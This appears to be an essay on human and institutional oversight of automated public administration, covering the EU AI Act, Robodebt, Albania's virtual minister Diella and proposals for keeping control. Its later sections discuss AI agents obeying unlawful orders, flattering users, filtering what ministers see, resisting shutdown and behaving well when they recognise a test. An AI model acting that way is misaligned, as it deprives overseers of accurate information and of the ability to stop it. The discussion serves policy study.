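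### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by regulating how suppliers build AI systems. The current text of its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

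Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by the starting date have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A housing agency that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to meet the requirements.

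Even then, compliance may be hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does too little about bias that comes from a system's design and the setting in which people use it. In the tenant's case, the supplier could provide a well-designed "reject" button, but the agency decides how long an official has to decide whether to use it. Another article of the Act does require agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't mention time, but a court might find that support includes it.

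### Reserving some decisions for people

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. If the rules say that an officer "may" accept a late application, the officer has discretion, so a machine may not make that decision alone.

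This line depends on how closely a court will check the authority's answer, not on how much human understanding the answer requires. If the rules said instead that the officer "must" accept a late application when the tenant has a good reason, German lawyers would usually see no discretion, because a court can decide for itself what counts as a good reason. Section 35a would then permit automation if another law allowed it, although judging the tenant's excuse would be no easier than before.

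Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code sets a looser rule for social benefits, allowing full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must still take account of relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic process would have missed, such as a stay in hospital. That helps only if the claimant has somewhere to report those facts. The British universal credit form had no question about an earlier start date, so it would have failed claimants under German law too.

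Finland's rules, which took effect in May 2023, do more to identify someone who can answer for a decision. An authority may automate a case only if it needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The software must follow rules that people drew up in advance, which excludes a system that learns its own rules from past appeals. Before using the system, the authority must formally decide to adopt it and document how it works. A person who receives an unfavourable automated decision must generally be able to request a correction free of charge, and a human official must handle the request.

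Finnish lawmakers had a constitutional reason for this. Officials in Finland are personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, so if no official makes a decision, nobody might be answerable for it. The reform makes the people who write the rules and approve the system answerable. This is close to asking the head of a housing agency to accept responsibility in advance, and it does not depend on anyone reading each file. However, Finland gives up the flexible, learning systems that might handle unusual claims best.

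### A letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether an automated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72. About A$335,000 of this was interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive.

In December 2014 a tax official typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich that the official never read. The letter said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, some A$318,000 less than the full debt, if he paid by 30 January, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake, and it agreed to waive only a small part of the interest.

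If the letter was a decision to waive the interest, the office could not decide the matter again. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not such a decision. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The official had sent the letter but had not made up his mind about the interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such situations would be rare.

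The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought that the official had acted within his authority, that the letter looked like a decision to everyone who received it, and that an agency should not be able to disown its letter by citing what its official had privately intended. The expectation that a decision involves human thought, he wrote, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

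Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether the traditional doctrines still suit such cases. A fully automated system performs the outward act but has no mental process, so if the majority's reasoning applied to it strictly, it would never make a decision. A refused tenant might then have no decision to appeal against, only a pending claim. The majority did say that its general description might not fit every legal question, and parliaments can avoid the problem by statute. Kerr mentioned an Australian law on business names under which a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. But such a law has to be in place before the letters go out, or the recipient may bear the loss, as Pintarich did.

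### What 41 policies assume

Laws like these rest on the assumption that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) tested that assumption against the evidence. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, such as an official's decision to approve a single refusal.

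Green collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automatic means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The sample was not random, and ten of the documents concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families, so the numbers are a poor guide to how common each approach is. However, the documents cover most of the promises governments make about human oversight.

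He finds little support for any of them. Rules against "solely" automated decisions encourage agencies to add a person who does nothing. Officials in many offices have real discretion, but they often use it badly. London police reviewing matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges have made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding a tool's advice to release defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

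None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" oversight precisely, and the usual ways of achieving it have worked less well than hoped. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not remove it.

Careful review can make decisions worse. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly. An official reviews them all and reverses 60 per cent of the wrong refusals, but also 3 per cent of the right ones. That corrects 12 errors and adds about 29, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 37. This happens even though the official is fairly good at the job, because there are far more right refusals to reverse by mistake than wrong ones to correct.

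Whether this is a bad result depends on how serious each kind of error is. The 12 corrections help tenants who were entitled to support, and the 29 new errors are payments to people who were not. The official does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment, and many people would think it far worse than that if the tenant lost their home. Green's evidence that people override algorithms "in detrimental ways" therefore depends partly on how researchers count errors, and a judge who detains more defendants may be giving weight to something the tool leaves out. Treating two defendants with the same score differently by race is much harder to defend.

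Some evidence supports human oversight. Green cites a study of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also reports that people do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's advice. In the housing office, an official would therefore read the hospital letter before seeing the recommendation, which is sensible but would use up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

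### Why people follow bad advice

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The housing system does not flag that a letter is missing from the file, so the official never looks for it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. The letter is in the file and proves that the tenant was in hospital, but the system recommends refusal and the official refuses.

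Green cites one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which explains both better than laziness does. An agency usually buys a system because it does the task better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes. This is harder than the original task because they must judge answers they could not have produced as reliably themselves. Staff also lose skill once the machine does the routine work, so a housing officer who has decided no claims for five years is a poor judge of whether the software decides them well.

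*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, measured how much bad advice from a language model harms doctors' diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

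The doctors in the trial were experts working in their own field, and they had been taught about the technology's weaknesses. But the trial was small and used cases on paper, where mistakes harmed nobody. Both groups had AI advice, so the result does not show that doctors would do better without it. A hospital would also soon stop using a system that was wrong half the time. Still, the trial shows that trained people pass on many of a machine's errors, which matters if a ministry is relying on its staff to stop them.

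People may be no better at catching unfairness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Few of them could have seen the pattern, because discrimination shows up only across many decisions, and anyone who reviews one file at a time sees only a single refusal.

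### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator shields the system's makers and its reputation from most of the damage.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because they relied on a control-room light that showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on human error. The operators did make mistakes, but a light that showed whether the valve had actually closed might have prevented them.

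This pattern predates computers, as *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, an earlier paper by Elish and Tim Hwang, shows in its history of autopilot and cruise control. As machines took over more of the flying and driving, the law kept focusing on human responsibility. Elish and Hwang therefore doubt that driverless cars will cause a legal crisis. Courts are likely to hold a person responsible, and the danger is that they will choose the wrong one.

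Green argues that oversight policies create such people on purpose, or at least in a way that suits agencies. An agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying that the staff have the final say. Austria's public employment service, for example, advertised the precision of a system that helped decide what support job seekers would get, but also called it a mere "second opinion".

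Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but thinks the chief and the suppliers bear more of the responsibility. His reason is that they chose to use the system in a city with a large Black population when it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

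Nobody has measured how often blame moves in this way, and a few striking cases cannot establish it. But the incentive is clear, because when an official's approval makes an automated refusal lawful, the official's name is on the refusal if it turns out to be wrong. A measure such as Douer and Meyer's might put that official's causal share near zero, but a disciplinary board would see that the official had signed the refusal.

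### Robodebt: the averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes officials from decisions. Several Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods, often a year. From 2015 the government compared those records with the income people had reported when claiming benefits, to find overpayments, and from 2016 it did so largely by computer. If the totals differed and the person did not provide an explanation, the system divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

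In a simplified example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | With the job | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit correctly paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | A$50 |

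The person reported everything honestly and received the right amount. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 from the job over the whole year, so the system calculates that the person was entitled to only A$50 in each fortnight of unemployment. It then claims back the other A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850 that the person does not owe. Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income but goes wrong for those whose work comes and goes, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

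Officials had used averaging before, but they had also checked discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The new scheme left that work to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Because officials no longer had to do the checking, the government could raise debts far faster than people could disprove them.

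### Who paid for it

People inside the government knew that the method was doubtful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this averaging did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was treating people wrongly. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, began ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed his rulings nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not learn of the rulings.

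Human oversight worked in the sense that several people saw the error and said so. But none of them had the power to stop the system, and the people who did have that power did not act until a recipient, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

The scale became clear in 2021, when the same court approved a class action settlement. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Commission also heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt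 notices.

Its report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding. In a sealed chapter, the report referred individuals to other bodies for possible action.

The consequences for those individuals were slow and modest. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two were former heads of department, and the commission could not penalise them because they had left. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February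 2025. By the end of 2024, five years after the government conceded that the method was unlawful, nobody had been prosecuted over it.

Elish's account would predict a scapegoat among the caseworkers, but the scheme had left them too little to do. Recipients bore the consequences first, because they had to disprove a calculation that nobody had checked. Taxpayers then bore the cost. The senior officials and ministers who had approved the scheme faced consequences last, after a court case, a class action and a Royal Commission.

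The rule fits on one line, and the people who wrote it could have predicted its errors by hand, as some of their colleagues did. The case therefore did not involve the kind of responsibility gap that philosophers attribute to learning machines. A rule about AI would not have helped much. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a formula that divides by 26 would probably fall outside Article 14. Germany's ban on automating discretion might not have applied either, because calculating a debt involves no discretion. The important question was whether the formula was lawful, and somebody needed to answer it publicly before the first letter went out.

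### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave the title of virtual minister to Diella, which had begun earlier in 2025 as an assistant on the state's public services website. When the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his cabinet on 11 September, he said that decisions about public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make tenders completely free of corruption.

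The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama himself responsible for creating and running Diella, the virtual minister. Diella could not be held responsible for anything, so the law needed a person who could be. If Rama had delegated the award of contracts to software, he would have remained answerable for every award. This arrangement is sound on paper, but a prime minister cannot examine thousands of tenders, and voters had heard that politicians no longer made the decisions.

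The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest while Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of the agency's own tenders. House arrest is not a finding of guilt, and the suspicions did not concern Diella's software. They still undermined the argument for appointing Diella, because it was supposed to end tender rigging and prosecutors suspected the heads of the agency that built it of that offence.

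By November 2026 the government was describing the project differently. On 17 November it presented a new centralised procurement system in which technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said that work on the electronic system was ready to begin. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* also treats AI in procurement as a future goal. As far as these announcements show, the minister appointed to take over tender decisions had not taken over any.

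Rama's speech at the presentation complicates the promise of human decisions. He said that drafting technical specifications, calculating price limits, and examining and evaluating bids would all be "under Diella's supervision". In this arrangement people decide and the machine supervises them, which reverses the usual roles. This has some merit, because a program that compares every specification with thousands of earlier ones might detect a contract written for one bidder, which an honest official with a single file could easily miss.

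It also puts pressure on that official to follow Diella's ratings. Suppose Diella rates one bid highest and the official prefers another. If the official overrules the rating, colleagues may suspect a bribe, but nobody will ask questions if the official follows it. Most people would follow it. The official would still make the decision in law, but Diella's rating would mostly determine it. If the contract turned out badly, the official who signed it would be the obvious person to blame, and AKSHI or whoever set the ratings would be less visible.

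Both governments made claims about the machine that obscured what people had done. Australia treated a formula's output as proof of a debt, and Albania presented software, Diella, as an incorruptible minister. In Australia, responsibility eventually went back to named officials, but only after outsiders had spent years establishing what those officials knew. Albania's government has said in advance that people will decide, which is better, but it has not yet said which people, how much time they will have or what happens to an official who disagrees with Diella.

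### Asking permission first

Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with "institutional oversight", which moves scrutiny from each decision to the choice to use the system at all. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms run unsupervised, or that they should stop using them.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify that choice in writing. He considers some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, unacceptable however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by open and rigorous tests. Software can do most or all of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, while people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people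 should decide by default, and the agency may add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that relies on human reviewers must also test them. Green suggests running experiments on the reviewers and the system together, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring them after launch. When he wrote, he had found no policy that required such a test before launch. A housing agency could run one cheaply by slipping 50 invented claims with known errors into the officials' queue. If the officials caught only five, the agency could no longer call their review a safeguard.

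In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the published justification before the system starts. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments must submit a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting before deciding. For national agencies, Green would extend the American procedure in which agencies publish proposed regulations, invite comments and explain how they responded.

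This might well have stopped Robodebt. Officials would have had to explain in writing why averaging was lawful, despite legal advice in 2014 that it was not. But cabinet did consider the scheme, and the Royal Commission found that cabinet had been misled. Approval protects people only if someone independent can check the agency's claims, preferably with access to its legal advice. Albania had something like the second stage without the first, since its parliament voted for a government that included Diella before anyone had published what Diella would decide or how well it made decisions.

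The proposal needs some updating. Green assumes that algorithms apply predetermined rules and so cannot handle decisions that call for judgement. Language models can now weigh a tenant's excuse, at least well enough to be worth testing, so the need for discretion is a weaker reason to exclude them than it was in 2022. Suppliers also replace their models every few months. If the elected council had to debate every new version, agencies would fall behind or stop seeking approval, but with only one debate at the start, the council would soon have approved a system that no longer existed. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the tests for every version and return to the council when the results or the system's powers changed significantly.

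Institutional oversight suits automated administration better than having a person approve every refusal, because people cannot sustain the attention this requires. It would let a state pay routine claims without human review, provided that someone had tested the system and a named office was responsible for it. A tenant who was wrongly refused would still need a way to reach a person, since testing before launch cannot account for evidence that arrives later, such as a hospital letter.

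## Whether people could keep control, or take it back

Suppose a party wins an election after promising to stop winter evictions, and its housing minister takes over a fully automated ministry. The law makes the minister responsible for every refusal and eviction, so tenants know whom to blame, but the minister may still be unable to keep the promise. To control the ministry, the minister must be able to find out what the system is doing, change it and, if necessary, have people do the work instead.

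Citizens can lose control in two opposite ways. The officials they elect may be unable to steer the machine, so voting doesn't change what the government does. Or officials may steer it so easily that nobody could stop them from cancelling the next election. A machine that carries out every order solves the first problem but creates the second.

### Officials who can say no

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025), the legal scholar Michael Livermore worries about too much obedience. He says liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. They can also resign or call a journalist. Principal-agent theory usually treats such behaviour as a fault, but Livermore thinks even an elected government should meet resistance, because it slows hasty or tyrannical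 uses of power.

He uses the word "algoarchy" for a state in which automation has removed this resistance. He thinks keeping a person in the loop would not prevent it, because workers who sit alone clicking "approve" have nobody to argue with.

An illegal order is much more likely to leak when many people have to carry it out. Suppose a minister wants to illegally cut off rent support to 10,000 tenants who joined a protest. If 200 housing officers must carry out the order, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. If five technicians can do the same thing by changing a setting, the chance is about 10 per cent. Real officials do not decide independently, since fear can silence a whole office and one leak can encourage others, but a minister who needs fewer people still faces fewer potential leakers.

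Friction also delays good policies. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, local officials in the South held up desegregation for years. Friction doesn't always stop bad policies either. Some officials objected to Robodebt, but their objections did not stop it. And an officer with enough freedom to resist the minister may also have enough to mistreat a tenant, which was the liberal reason for automating the officer's work. A state could try to remove officers' freedom to refuse a valid claim while protecting their freedom to refuse an unlawful order. But officers can refuse an order only if the ministry still needs them to carry it out.

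### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could instead try to build AI that refuses to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get the people they serve into trouble. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to help, but AI henchmen would not refuse.

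They also explain why punishment after the event would work badly. In their example, an American prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff did not know the note was false, and the state itself may be immune. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), scholars who met in Cambridge disagreed about how well liability would restrain companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that it would restrain a government's agents less than its human officials.

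O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before giving them power. An agent that scored too low on obeying the law could not take the post, much as a serious criminal conviction can keep someone out of the FBI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, make clear that the tests would have to include instructions to break the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build agents that will keep obeying the law.

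Even an agent that always follows the law needs a way to determine what the law is. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it to the whole country. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, which ties it to a human authority. The prediction would have to leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. But many legal questions inside government never reach a court. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents had to accept these, a president could give an order and also declare it lawful. Courts could also have too much power if one judge's ruling changed every agent's behaviour at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

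In Robodebt, this choice could have affected whether the debt notices were sent. Early legal advice had gone against averaging, so an agent that predicted court rulings might well have refused to send them, while one that had to accept the department's own view would have sent them all.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the limit on obedience because elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them, whereas an AI company would usually have to choose the ethics. But a law-following agent carries out any lawful order, however foolish or cruel. If parliament had legalised the averaging, the agent would have sent every notice on the first day. Some human officials would still have warned the press or found reasons to wait. Law-following agents could therefore be good protection against a coup but do little to stop a bad policy that a majority supports.

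### Whoever writes the first draft

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a ruler can keep the formal right to decide while whoever prepares the decisions gains the practical power to govern, without anyone seizing it. For example, a new minister might order a stop to winter evictions, and the system would obey because the order is lawful. But the minister may know about evictions only from the system's summaries, and may have chosen the policy from a list that the system drafted.

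Niu finds the pattern in three episodes from imperial China. In the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs at first carried urgent military documents and eventually decided which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule alone, which left more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document on a slip of paper. Emperors could reject the draft and write their own answer in red ink, but approving the draft was much easier.

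Each episode has a counterpart in current AI. Language models trained on people's approval tend to agree with the user. Search software determines which documents a model reads before it answers. An official can sign a fluent draft in a second, but checking it might take a day. If the ministry's system finds 50 ways to reduce winter evictions and shows the minister only three, the minister still has a real choice, but a much smaller one than it appears.

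Niu chose the Chinese cases to illustrate the argument, so they show how this could happen but not how often it does. Rulers have also regained control. Qing emperors bypassed the secretariat by having officials send secret reports straight to the palace, although a new council soon developed to handle these reports.

Niu also looked for signs of the trap in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu tested whether a country that had put more of its public services online was then less likely to have an AI failure recorded in a public database. The study compared each country with itself over time, using a United Nations index of online services that runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident the following year. The index did not predict the number of incidents per person. Niu suggests that digital administrations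 may absorb failures before the public hears of them.

This is weak evidence. The main result, from 80 yearly observations, is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. A second method gives a significant result but could use only six of the countries. The database includes failures by private companies, which a ministry's online services would do little to hide. Niu accepts that a country with fewer recorded failures may simply have had fewer failures.

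That last uncertainty would trouble the minister more than the statistics, because a system that hid every problem would produce the same reassuring reports as one that solved them all. The minister needs some source of information that does not pass through the system.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from ministers to everyone, arguing that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any revolt by machines. People influence these institutions explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot run without them. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. If AI does the work and taxes on AI profits fund the state, that reason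 weakens, even if elections continue. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also use the money to influence policy.

Oil states are a partial test of whether people can keep control of a government that depends on them less. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil have less need to listen to taxpayers and tend to be less democratic. Yet Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners are another reason for some optimism, since parties court their votes even though most no longer work. Explicit control, such as voting, evidently has some effect even when a government has less need of people's taxes or work. But it depends on officials and soldiers who will accept the result of an election, and an automated state might need very few of them.

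*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the leaders of states and top AI companies would be unlikely to lose power unless the machines pursued goals that nobody had intended. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. This is a good objection to the idea that everybody would lose control together, but ordinary people, such as tenants, could still lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, but it would not undo automation already in place.

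### Nobody left to take over

People may stop learning a skill well before machines replace it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects software to decide housing claims has little reason to train as a housing officer, and the ministry has little reason to pay for the training.

Rebuilding the skill takes time. If a ministry receives a million claims a year and each takes a person an hour, it needs 625 full-time officers working 1,600 hours a year. Suppose it has kept 50, and every officer can train one recruit a year. It will have 100 officers after one year, 400 after three and 800 after four. A ministry that kept nobody would first have to ask retired officers to come back and train recruits.

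Tenants cannot wait four years for their rent support. The minister may have the legal right to switch the system off but would not dare to, and the supplier would know this. AI could speed up the training, or the ministry could replace one machine with another. Replacing the machine would restore some choice between machines but leave the ministry just as dependent on having one.

### Suppliers and the people who set the objective

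A supplier can gain control simply because leaving it would cost too much. Suppose it charges £20 million a year and a rival would charge £14 million, but switching would cost £60 million. Over five years, staying would cost £100 million and leaving would cost £130 million. The supplier could raise its price to almost £26 million a year and staying would still be cheaper.

Losing control over policy would be worse than overpaying. If the minister asks for a pause in winter evictions and the supplier replies that the change will take until April, the ministry may have no way of knowing whether this is true. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that public bodies can lose the ability to govern a system before it starts running if they cannot write adequate requirements into the contract, evaluate the supplier's claims or challenge its failures.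 They want the state to be able to enforce accountability for the data, computers and networks it relies on, whoever owns them. They do not propose state ownership as the solution, because a government can also run an opaque system.

They also object to decisions that bind people who had no part in them. A government could do this deliberately by choosing an objective that outlasts its majority. Livermore gives public procurement as an example. Giving a contract to a relative is corrupt, but contracts can also help a newly established community gain a place in political life. A governing coalition could lock in neutral-looking criteria that shut such groups out. For instance, a rule that gives extra points for previous public contracts favours firms that did well under the last government, even though it mentions no party.

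An objective could even lead the machine to treat citizens' disagreement as a mistake. Hughes discusses "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Hughes compares this to a Communist Party that claims to know the workers' true interests better than they do. If a tenant voted against the machine's housing policy, the machine might decide that she would support it if she were wiser. Citizens could not use elections to correct such a government, because it would treat their votes as evidence about their wishes and not as instructions.

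### Keeping a way back

Each way of keeping control costs something, and most of them make the government less than fully automated.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Less certainty for tenants and suppliers | Permanent authority for the machine |
| A retained human service | Salaries, and less consistent decisions | Automation of every case |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Delays for some tenants | Uninterrupted machine government |
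| Rival systems | Building and checking everything twice | A single machine with the final say |
| Records of rejected options | Slower policymaking | Policy without human review |
| Automated oversight by citizens | Risks to privacy, and public money for tools | Secrecy, but little automation |

Britain already sets an expiry date on one dangerous power, its armed forces. Parliament must renew the legislation behind them at least every five years, a practice that goes back to a 1689 ban on keeping a peacetime army without its consent. Parliament could also set an expiry date on a machine's authority. But renewing the army's powers has become routine, partly because hardly anyone wants to be without an army. Renewing the housing system's authority would be just as much a formality if no tenant would be paid after it lapsed.

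Expiry dates therefore work much better alongside a human service that could take over. The ministry could employ 50 officers to decide 80,000 randomly chosen claims a year, 8 per cent of the total. At £50,000 each, they would cost £2.5 million. The officers would keep their skills, and their decisions would give the minister information that did not come from the machine. If they refused 6 per cent of claims and the machine refused 11 per cent, there would be reason to investigate. However, this arrangement would give up some of the equal treatment that many liberals hoped automation would bring.

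The officers would also need to practise taking over. Once a year, the ministry could switch the system off in one small region for a week and keep paying existing tenants at last month's rate. A national rehearsal would quickly produce a backlog, because fifty officers can decide about 1,500 claims a week and the whole country sends in about 19,000. A regional one could still show whether anyone can read the records without the software. It could not prove that the system would accept a real shutdown. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI agents with the wrong goals may resist attempts to halt them, and an agent might behave well because it recognised the rehearsal. The ministry should therefore keep a way to stop the system that does not depend on its cooperation, such as control over the account the system pays from.

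Rival systems would give the minister something to switch to. Two systems could each decide half of the claims and recheck the other's work. If their decisions differed on 2 per cent of a million claims, people would have 20,000 cases to settle, a year's work for about 13 officers. Rival systems could also help with policy, especially if the opposition had its own system and access to the same data. The two systems would need models from different companies to reduce the risk of shared faults.

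Niu would add checks and delays at the point where the machine prepares a decision. The system would record the evidence it found but left out, and why. Anyone approving a serious decision would have to wait and examine the evidence, and each recommendation would come with a case against it. Staff independent of the developers could block a new version of the system. The minister would not read about all 47 rejected ways to reduce evictions, but an auditor might notice that rent caps never reached the shortlist. Niu expects that organisations under pressure to work quickly will avoid such delays unless regulations or public contracts require them.

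### Automating the citizens' side

Hughes would help citizens keep up with an automated state rather than slow the automation. He considers public meetings, voluntary associations, journalists and demonstrations inadequate for monitoring such a state. He thinks citizens would need automated tools to monitor those in power, and others to debate, organise and make decisions. Eventually they would also need devices that improved their own thinking.

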